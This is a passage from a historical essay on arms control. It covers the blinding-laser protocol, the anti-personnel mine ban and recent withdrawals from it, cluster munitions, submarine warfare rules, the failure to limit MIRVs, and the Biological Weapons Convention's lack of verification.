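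This record rests on the absence of known cases, and a violation might be hard to prove. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier saw a red flash from the direction of an Iraqi bunker and immediately lost the sight in his left eye. Doctors found burns consistent with a laser. Had the protocol applied, investigators would also have had to show what the Iraqi device was for, because a rangefinder could have caused the same wound lawfully. Widespread use would be much harder to hide, since hospitals would see many soldiers with the same injury.

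Most of the argument since has been about dazzlers, which are lasers intended to cause only glare. When the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that they might be blinding weapons in disguise. A laser beam spreads as it travels. If it is already much wider at 100 metres than when it left the weapon, it is roughly a hundred times more intense there than at one kilometre. A beam strong enough to dazzle someone far away may therefore blind someone close by, whatever the designer intended.

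States have also used lasers outside war. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of blinding the crew of the Philippine vessel BRP Malapascua, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). The incident was dangerous, but it did not break the ban, because the reported blindness was temporary and the two countries were not at war. The delegates in Vienna intended the protocol to cover international and civil wars, and did not take up an Austrian proposal to apply it in peacetime as well.

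Lasers are now spreading as weapons against machines, which the protocol permits. In August 2026 the American military used one to shoot down three drug cartel drones near the Mexican border (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). A few days later the US Navy's top officer ordered the Navy to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible (Ceder 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). More of these weapons will probably mean more accidental eye injuries, and then the duty to take precautions may matter as much as the ban.

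### Lasers as a precedent

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban as a precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written for CCW delegates in 2015, argues that states can act on moral objections and fear of proliferation before a weapon has caused mass casualties. It adds that the ban did not hold back useful technology, since armies still use lasers to guide weapons and surgeons use them to correct eyesight. It also suggests that the stigma attached to blinding lasers has restrained even states that never joined the ban.

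Crootof replies that the ban succeeded because states gave up little by accepting it. They knew what a blinding laser could do, they had other ways to achieve the same military result, and the rule was narrow enough that it did not affect their other lasers. She finds that almost none of this is true of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, but says that the greater power of autonomous weapons makes a ban on them more urgent. That argument does not give the states that own such weapons a reason to accept a ban.

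The laser case is more useful as evidence about how campaigns work. In January 1995 the American government said that a ban would do more harm than good, but it changed its mind after outsiders published details of its laser programmes and senior officials checked whether the armed forces needed the weapons. If Perry's officers had said they did, the United States could have used the consensus rule to block the protocol. Landmines, the subject for which France had requested the conference, were harder to agree on. The Vienna session deadlocked over them, and the parties adopted amended rules only when they met again in Geneva in May 1996.

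## The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines

Anti-personnel mines are small explosive charges that go off when somebody steps on them or catches a tripwire. The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, store or trade them. In December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect on 1 March 1999. Unlike blinding lasers, which few soldiers had ever seen, mines were in almost every army's stocks, and many armies were laying them during the talks. The ban's supporters secured it by going ahead without the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

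### A three-dollar weapon

In the mid-1990s about 130 states had stockpiles of anti-personnel mines, which campaigners estimated at more than 260 million in total. The simplest mines cost about $3 to make, but removing one from the ground cost several hundred dollars, because a deminer usually has to find it by hand.

Armies lay anti-personnel mines mainly to slow infantry, and often to stop soldiers from removing anti-tank mines. Military manuals say that minefields should be fenced, mapped and watched by troops. In the civil wars in Cambodia, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan, fighters seldom did this. They put mines on footpaths, in fields and around wells, often to keep villagers away, and left them there when the front moved. In 1991 American human rights researchers estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb to a mine.

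The US State Department guessed in 1994 that 80 to 110 million mines lay in the ground in 64 countries. The Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Both figures helped the campaign for a ban, but nobody had counted the mines or the victims. By 1998 the State Department had cut its estimate to 60 to 70 million mines.

Six aid and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Some of them ran clinics or cleared mines in affected countries, so they could describe the injuries firsthand. The ICRC publicly called for a ban in February 1994. Governments generally replied that their armies needed the mines.

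### The Red Cross study of military value

The ICRC asked Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the United Nations on clearing mines, to examine that claim. In *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), he reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 to determine whether soldiers had laid mines as their manuals required and whether the mines had affected the result. Officers from several countries met in Geneva in February 1996 to go through his draft and unanimously endorsed its conclusions.

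Blagden found no war in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Armies rarely laid them according to the rules, because troops under attack do not have time to mark and map a minefield. Attackers can find a way through a minefield that nobody is watching, and soldiers often walked into their own side's mines. He accepted that the mines had some tactical value in particular conditions, but judged it far smaller than the harm they did to civilians.

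The study judged mines by whether they decided wars, a standard that few $3 weapons could meet. A company commander cares more about whether mines will delay an attack for ten minutes. The evidence was also thin because armies had seldom recorded what their mines achieved, so a missing record of success might mean that the mines had failed or only that nobody wrote it down. The ICRC had also called for a ban two years before it published the study.

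But the armies that wanted to keep mines had little evidence of their military value either. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines, most of them anti-tank, in the 1991 Gulf War. When Congress's auditors asked in 2002, the Pentagon could offer no firm evidence that the mines had destroyed or slowed any Iraqi force.

The strongest military case for mines was the defence of South Korea. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border with North Korea, which has one of the world's largest armies, and American commanders planned to scatter mines in front of an invasion to delay it until reinforcements arrived. American generals disagreed about this. In April 1996, 15 retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. One of them, James Hollingsworth, had commanded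 troops in Korea and thought mines would hinder a mobile American defence. In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the regional commands wrote to Congress opposing a ban.

The study could not settle the argument over Korea because its evidence was strongest for civil wars and fast-moving campaigns, where nobody stayed to guard the mines. A country preparing to defend a known stretch of border against a much larger army can watch its minefields and cover them with guns. Poland and Finland made a similar argument when they left the treaty.

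### From Geneva to Ottawa

In Geneva in May 1996, the parties to the CCW adopted amended rules that let armies go on using anti-personnel mines if each contained enough metal for a detector to find. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days. Other mines had to do the same unless troops fenced, marked and guarded the area. States could put off the costliest requirements for up to nine years. The rules covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person touched them, so a manufacturer could claim that a mine had some other main purpose. The CCW worked by consensus, and the states that relied most on mines would have blocked a stricter text.

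That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that supported a ban. Each government decided for itself whether it belonged there. Fifty came as participants and 24 as observers. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not consulted Canada's main allies, and several were annoyed.

Austria wrote the first draft, and governments worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final conference in Oslo in September 1997. There, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, and campaigners could attend and speak. Britain and France at first wanted to negotiate in another Geneva body that works by consensus, but both joined Canada's effort after elections in spring 1997 brought in new governments. Diana, Princess of Wales, drew worldwide attention to landmines in January by walking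 through a partly cleared minefield in Angola. She died on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened.

The United States joined the negotiations only that August. It asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines, a nine-year delay and the right to withdraw during a war. The other delegations would not accept these terms. Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

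### What the method gained and lost

Under Canada's method, the governments agreed on a text 11 months after Axworthy's invitation, whereas the talks on chemical weapons had taken more than 20 years.

The 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, meaning mines that their victims set off. Its drafters dropped the word "primarily" from the definition and allowed no reservations. Even a mine that destroys itself after a day is illegal. Mines that a soldier fires by remote control are legal, as are mines meant for vehicles, even if they have a device that explodes when somebody tampers with them. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, which they can ask to extend, to clear their minefields.

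The treaty's verification is weak. Members report on their stocks every year and can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect, but the treaty has no standing inspectors. The ICBL does most of the monitoring, and its researchers compile a yearly survey. Late in 2025, Landmine Monitor (2025), the latest survey, counted 166 members and 31 states outside the treaty.

The method's main drawback was the absence of the largest military powers. In 1999 campaigners estimated that China and Russia alone held more than half of the world's anti-personnel mines. An exception for Korea might have brought in the United States, but other governments with dangerous neighbours would probably have asked for exceptions too. It would not have brought in the other four, which were not seriously negotiating. The supporters gave up a small chance of American membership to get a clear rule for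 everybody else.

### Cluster munitions

Norway used the same method ten years later against cluster munitions. Many of their bomblets fail to explode on landing and then behave like mines. Israel scattered up to four million bomblets over southern Lebanon in 2006, most of them in the last three days of the war. When the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. Britain agreed to give up its stock after Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled his defence ministry.

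By the end of 2023 the members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 179 million bomblets. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of this treaty, as they had stayed out of the mine ban. The American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. But in July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty.

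### Stocks, trade and casualties

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, including about seven million destroyed by Italy, once a leading exporter. Many of these mines were old, and some governments would have scrapped them anyway. Finland is better evidence of the treaty's effect. It stayed out until 2012 because its army wanted to keep its mines, then joined and destroyed about a million.

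Estimated stocks have also fallen in countries outside the treaty. Russia discarded millions of mines that had passed their safe storage life. The estimate for China fell from 110 million to about five million, mostly because the first figure was probably far too high. The fall in the world total, which campaigners now put at under 50 million, is therefore weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

Legal trade in anti-personnel mines had almost stopped before the treaty existed. The United States halted exports in 1992, and Israel and Russia restricted theirs in 1994. The campaign, rather than the treaty, probably deserves the credit.

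The effect on casualties is hardest to judge. Landmine Monitor recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. These counts include casualties from unexploded shells and bomblets and miss many victims in countries at war. The treaty helped reduce casualties by setting deadlines for clearance and giving donors a reason to pay for it. Mozambique, one of the most heavily mined countries, finished clearing its known minefields in 2015. The end of wars mattered at least as much. Cambodia's recorded casualties fell from 4,320 in 1996 to 58 in 2018, but its civil war ended in the late 1990s.

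After 2013 the numbers rose again, largely because of wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Many of the victims stepped on mines that armed groups had made. The treaty bans homemade mines that the victim sets off, but only states can join it, and it did little to restrain these groups. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that armed groups had used mines in at least 13 countries between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025.

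### Stigma and the holdouts

Supporters of the ban argue that it also restrains states that never joined, because using mines has become shameful. The United States is their best example. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026, Arms Control Association) describes an American record up to 2024 that is close to that of a member. Since the treaty, the United States had used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It had made no new ones and had given none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine. It had also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. President Biden's 2022 policy limited American use to Korea.

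Some of this restraint probably reflected a lack of need. After 1991 the United States mostly fought as an invader or an occupier, and such an army loses more from mines than it gains. India and Pakistan are a better test of the stigma, because they felt threatened by each other. Both mined their border when they came close to war in December 2001, and India laid an estimated two million mines. Stigma didn't prevent this, nor did it stop Russia from mining large parts of Ukraine from 2022.

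The American restraint then ended in two steps. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration said it would give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025, according to Abramson, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the 2022 policy. The new policy lets regional commanders use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time, anywhere in the world. A government can cancel its own policy with a memo, whereas members of the treaty have to give six months' notice before they withdraw. Stigma probably made American officials use mines less than they would have otherwise, but mainly where they had little use for them anyway.

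### The withdrawals

Between 27 June and 20 August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. No state had left it before. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, Finland left in January 2026, and Poland left on 20 February. All five border Russia, and they had joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely.

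In its notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland calls the treaty a vital instrument and announces the decision "with deep regret". It argues that a hostile state could take advantage of Poland's restraint. Poland knew when it ratified the treaty in 2012 that Russia was not a member, but war had since become more likely.

The war in Ukraine also changed what officers thought mines could do. In the summer of 2023, deep Russian minefields under the watch of drones and artillery helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive. This fits Blagden's finding that mines work only if somebody watches them and can fire on whoever tries to cross. Drones make both much easier. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, said that what the Ukrainians told the Finns about mines was one reason Finland left the treaty.

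Norway also borders Russia but has said it will remain a member, so the threat did not force every neighbour to leave. However, Norway's border with Russia is less than 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300.

The treaty's withdrawal rules may have hastened the exits. A withdrawal takes effect six months after the notice, but if the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when civilians needed it most. The rule binds a state that has been invaded, but it also gives a state that fears invasion a strong reason to leave early.

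Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced a "suspension" instead. The treaty has no provision for this, and in December the other members declared that Ukraine's obligations still applied. Ukraine had struggled to comply even before the full-scale invasion, when it still had about three million Soviet-era mines that it should have destroyed by 2010. Its government has been investigating reports that its troops used mines around the city of Izium in 2022, and the latest Landmine Monitor, published in November 2026, found that Ukraine has been using them. The other members have not punished Ukraine, because few want to penalise a country for defending itself against an invader that never accepted the ban.

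Governments also reacted mildly to the five exits. In their final report the members expressed "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American states thought too weak. *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*, by a Polish writer for Amnesty International, criticizes the European Union for not condemning the exits at all, although it had paid for mine clearance and campaigned against the weapon for decades. Other threatened governments may conclude that leaving does them little diplomatic harm.

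### New factories

The countries that left now have to rebuild what they scrapped. Finland wants to buy a million mines for about €100 million, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), and hopes that Finnish companies will begin making them in 2028. It is buying at home partly because most of its usual partners are still in the treaty, which forbids them to make or sell mines. The ban therefore still constrains a country after it has left, at least for a few years.

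Poland's plans are larger and less settled. When the treaty took effect for Poland in 2013, the country had 16,957 mines left to destroy, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland*. One estimate reported by Polskie Radio is that Poland would need 1.2 to 1.5 million mines for its border, based on the roughly 1,500 that Russian forces used per square kilometre of front. But the army's purchasing agency has been consulting companies about more than ten million, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. One bidder is Belma, a state-owned company in Bydgoszcz, whose chairman also expects demand from the Baltic states, which would revive the trade in anti-personnel mines within Europe.

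### Casualties in 2025

Mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 1,955 people and injured 4,930 in 2025, according to the latest Landmine Monitor, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Including a few dozen people whose fate is unknown, there were 6,929 casualties, the highest total since 2020 and about 10 per cent more than in 2024. About 84 per cent were civilians.

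The withdrawals did not cause this rise, because all five states were still bound by the treaty for nearly the whole year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria. Neither country is a member of the treaty, and together they had half of the world's casualties. Syria's figure rose by more than half in a year because people were returning home after the fall of Assad. That increase accounts for more than four-fifths of the global rise.

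ABC News lists new use of mines in the same period by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, of which only Ukraine is a treaty member. Thailand has accused Cambodia, another member, of laying mines on their border in 2025, which Cambodia denies. Lebanon has joined the treaty, which still binds 162 states after the five exits.

Deminers around the world destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland's first order would be for almost nine times as many. Mikkonen says that Finland will lay no live mines in peacetime and will know where all its mines are after a war. To know that, its soldiers would have to map their minefields while under attack, which Blagden found armies seldom managed.

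## Failed limits on submarines, multiple warheads and biological weapons

The five agreements described so far changed what armies built or kept, if only for a while. Three other attempts achieved much less. States wrote rules for submarines that captains could not follow safely. They left missiles with several warheads out of their talks until they could no longer check a ban with satellites and radars. They banned biological weapons in a treaty with no means of catching a member that cheated.

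### Submarines and the crews of merchant ships

Naval law from before the submarine let a warship stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and seize any war supplies. Sometimes the warship could also sink the merchant ship, but only after making sure the crew was safe. Russia proposed banning submarines at The Hague in 1899, but the other delegates voted against it. Many of them thought submarines would only ever defend coasts. German submarine captains followed the old law when the First World War began, but they soon started sinking merchant ships without warning, and from February 1917 they did so without restriction.

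Britain, which depended on imported food, proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22. According to Scharre and Lamberth, France and others replied that the problem was how captains had used submarines, not the submarines themselves. The delegates therefore applied the rules for surface ships to submarines. A submarine that could not obey them had to let the merchant ship go, according to the treaty text published by the ICRC.

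That treaty never took effect, but Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept its main rule. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew "in a place of safety", unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another ship was close enough for the people in them to survive the weather. The five main naval powers confirmed the rule in a protocol in November 1936 and invited other states to accept it. Germany did so within weeks. The UK government's list of the states that joined, *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, includes Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia, which accepted in 1937 and gave up nothing by doing so because they had no coast.

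A 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article explained why submarines could not obey the rules for attacking merchant ships. A merchant ship that saw a submarine on the horizon could usually escape, so the submarine had to approach underwater and surface just ahead of the ship. It then had a few minutes to order the ship to stop while a torpedo could still hit it. Even if the ship stopped and let the submarine's crew search it, the submarine could not lawfully sink the ship because it had no room for the people on board.

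Surfacing was also dangerous. A freighter could ram a surfaced submarine, and a submarine with a shell hole in its hull could not dive. Britain armed its merchant ships in both world wars, and by 1939 even an unarmed ship could radio a submarine's position to British warships. The 1930 rule did not specify whether a ship still counted as a merchant ship if it carried a gun or reported submarines by radio.

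On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rules because he hoped to avoid a full war with Britain and keep the United States out. That evening the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia north-west of Ireland, killing more than 100 people. Its captain said he mistook the liner for an armed cruiser. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes how Britain assumed that the attack was deliberate and took new defensive measures, which German submarine officers then cited when they asked for the restrictions to be lifted. Within weeks they were allowed to attack without warning any ship that sailed without lights near Britain or used its radio after being stopped. By October Germany had dropped most of its limits on attacking British trade, and Britain did the same for German trade in the spring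 of 1940.

The United States had entered the First World War partly because of German submarine attacks, but it abandoned the rule within hours of being attacked in the Second. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. StrategyPage's *Book Review* reports that Joel Holwitt, an American submarine officer who wrote a history of the decision, rejects the common view that the order was simply a response to Pearl Harbor.

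After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the 1936 protocol by ordering his captains not to rescue crews, as CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* explains. The judges sentenced him to ten years in prison for other crimes. They said they had not counted the submarine offences because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships without warning. The protocol is still in force and has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, a Swedish copy of the Red Cross record.

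Scharre and Lamberth argue that the limit failed because submarines lost their main advantage if they obeyed it. Legro puts more weight on the beliefs of each navy. German submarine officers had trained to attack trade and seized on reasons to do so, while the Royal Navy thought such attacks had little value. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon let the German liner Bremen go, as the rules required. Legro's evidence shows that a captain could obey, but it also suggests that obedience was easiest for a navy that did not think it needed to sink merchant ships.

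Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could have agreed to a simpler rule that allowed submarines to attack only warships. A captain could have obeyed it without surfacing, and the other side would have noticed a violation at once. But Germany had far fewer surface ships than Britain, and attacking British supplies was its best way of fighting at sea. This rule would probably have lasted longer than the 1936 protocol but not survived a long war.

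### How one missile came to carry several warheads

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In 1964 the United States fielded a submarine missile with three, but all three fell around the same target. Engineers then added a small manoeuvring stage, known as a bus, which separates from the rocket after the engines burn out. The bus releases one warhead, changes its speed and direction slightly, and then releases another towards a different target. A warhead delivered in this way is called a MIRV, short for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. The Minuteman III, which the United States deployed in 1970, carried three MIRVs, and the submarine-launched Poseidon of 1971 could carry up to 14.

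Washington wanted MIRVs partly to counter the defences around Moscow. Some air force officers disliked giving up one large warhead for several small ones and would have preferred more missiles, as Brendan Green and Austin Long show in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016). Civilians at the Pentagon persuaded them, partly by agreeing to pay for a new multi-megaton warhead that the officers wanted.

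MIRVs made a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. If each missile has ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. American officials came to fear this in the 1970s. The Pentagon's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, says that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have wiped out the Minuteman force.

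### The test ban that came too late

Before August 1968, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had tested a missile with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. Satellites and radars could detect test flights, so a test ban would have been fairly easy to check, and no military would rely on an untested bus, the stage that releases the warheads. Once testing was over, satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviet Union refused inspections that would have revealed the number. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help, which was possible with a test ban but not with a ban on deployment.

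*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) describes how Washington missed the opportunity to ban MIRVs. In January 1967, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that any ban would need on-site inspections. President Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to ban MIRVs but did not say so while preparing for talks, because they wanted the military's support for the American position. The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Four days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which stopped the talks from starting. Raymond Garthoff, then a State Department official, believes that Johnson and Rusk would have offered to ban both MIRVs and missile defences.

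Nixon did not begin talks until November 1969. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, urged him to stop testing MIRVs while there was still time, and in April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke publicly proposed a moratorium. Kissinger told Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options. By June the United States had tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles seven times and planned 21 more tests within a year.

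In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban both the testing and the deployment of MIRVs, but only with on-site inspections. The Soviets, who were behind and wanted to finish developing their own MIRVs, offered a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing. But if both sides could test, neither could rely on satellites to check that the other was not deploying them.

The agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 alongside the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. The Soviet Union could keep 1,607 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 on the Soviet side. According to the Stimson Center, John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had told Congress in 1969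 that MIRVs could become negotiable if the Soviets turned out not to be defending their cities. The ABM Treaty kept Soviet defences very small, which weakened the original argument for MIRVs, but the United States went on deploying them.

American superiority did not last. The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kissinger said that year that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world full of MIRVs. He later explained the decision to go ahead in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, writing that MIRVs were the only new offensive programme Congress was paying for, that he had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that the Soviets had ignored hints that Washington might discuss a ban. Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2016), finds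 the regret unconvincing. He argues that officials knew warhead numbers would soar, and that they turned down a test ban they could have verified without inspectors because they wanted to keep their freedom of action.

Historians also disagree about whether a ban would have made the world safer. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, two Russian specialists writing in the same collection as Green and Long, think that an early limit would have made the rivalry much less intense and dangerous. Green and Long answer that American leaders wanted accurate MIRVs because they feared that otherwise allies would lose confidence and Moscow would become bolder. Kieninger calls the decision a self-defeating mistake.

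A ban on flight tests before August 1968 is the change most likely to have kept MIRVs out of service. The evidence for this comes mostly from American files. Moscow had rejected a freeze in 1964 because it was behind, and it might have refused a test ban in 1968 because it was behind in MIRVs too. But a ban would also have stopped the Americans from getting further ahead.

### START II and the end of New START

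Later negotiators partly solved the problem of counting hidden warheads. The SALT II agreement of 1979 counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the START treaty of 1991 added inspections in which each side could count the warheads on the other's missiles.

In January 1993 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on land-based missiles. The two countries had already fielded thousands of these warheads. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996, but the Russian parliament delayed for years. Land-based missiles with many warheads were the core of Russia's force, while the United States had more of its warheads on submarines, where the treaty still allowed MIRVs. To keep up, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead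 missiles, which it could not afford. NATO's expansion and its bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 also made Russian legislators less willing to help Washington.

The Russian parliament finally approved START II in April 2000, on condition that the United States accept side agreements that would have preserved the ABM Treaty. The US Senate never voted on them. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it. Earlier approval in Moscow might have brought START II into force before the argument over missile defence worsened, but Russia could still have withdrawn in 2002.

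By 2014 the United States had unilaterally cut each Minuteman III to one warhead. Peterson (2016) says in *The Second Coming of MIRVs* that the Obama administration did this to reduce the incentive for any country to strike first. Russia instead put MIRVs on a new land-based missile.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each decide how to divide them among its missiles. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving no treaty limits on either country's long-range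 nuclear weapons. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, and each can carry up to three warheads, so refitting them all could add up to 800 warheads without building new missiles.

China also has land-based missiles with MIRVs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that India tested one in March 2024 and that Pakistan and North Korea appear to be pursuing the technology. A test ban between Washington and Moscow would not have bound any of these countries, although they might have pursued MIRVs later than they did if no one had shown that the technology worked.

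### Biological weapons and a ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. The army had developed anthrax and other diseases as weapons since the 1940s, and trials over the Pacific had shown that an aircraft could spread living germs over a very large area. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons. Nixon's advisers argued that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. They also argued that germs worked slowly and could spread unpredictably, and that a cheap way to kill many people would mostly help countries weaker than the United States.

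The renunciation made a treaty easier to reach. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids members to make or keep germs and toxins in types and amounts with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Like the later chemical convention, it defines the weapon by its purpose. But the treaty provided for no inspectors and required no declarations. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this partly because they thought biological weapons had so little military value that cheating would hardly matter.

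The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine company but secretly developed weapons. By the late 1980s the programme, including the army's laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was built to produce hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime, and scientists elsewhere worked on antibiotic-resistant strains.

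In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. An outside team could not visit the city until 1992. It was led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons. The team plotted where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

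Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They saw chambers for testing germs as aerosols and far more production capacity than vaccines needed, although their hosts denied any weapons work. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to further visits. The visits ended within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

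Historians have not settled why the Soviet Union cheated. Some stress the influence of Soviet biologists, who promised the army new weapons from genetic engineering and gained money and laboratories in return. Garthoff has argued that American intelligence contributed by feeding the Soviets false reports that the United States was still secretly working on biological weapons. Soviet officials may well have doubted Nixon's announcement anyway, since they could not check it. Most of the documents that would show what Soviet leaders believed are still closed.

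### The verification talks of 1995 to 2001

In 1995, after the Soviet revelations, members of the Convention began to negotiate an inspection system. Germs are harder to police than chemical weapons. A state does not need to keep a large stock, because a gram of bacteria that doubled every hour would become more than a tonne after 20 hours, given enough tanks and nutrients. The same tanks can make vaccines, and workers can clean them before inspectors arrive. Allied inspectors faced a milder version of this problem in Germany after 1918. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that many of the 7,000 German factories could make both military and civilian goods, and that the inspectors struggled to tell which machines were for weapons.

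By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept some routine visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, saying its measures would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and the secrets of drug companies. That December the United States also tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the talks collapsed.

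Supporters of the text thought that even imperfect visits would make a large programme riskier to run. Critics feared, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons, that a visit that found nothing would make a cheating state appear compliant. The visits of 1991 offer some support to both sides. Experts who visited the Soviet laboratories recognised their purpose, even though their hosts had months to prepare. But a defector had already told the experts where to look, and a small programme hidden in an ordinary drug plant would have been much harder to spot.

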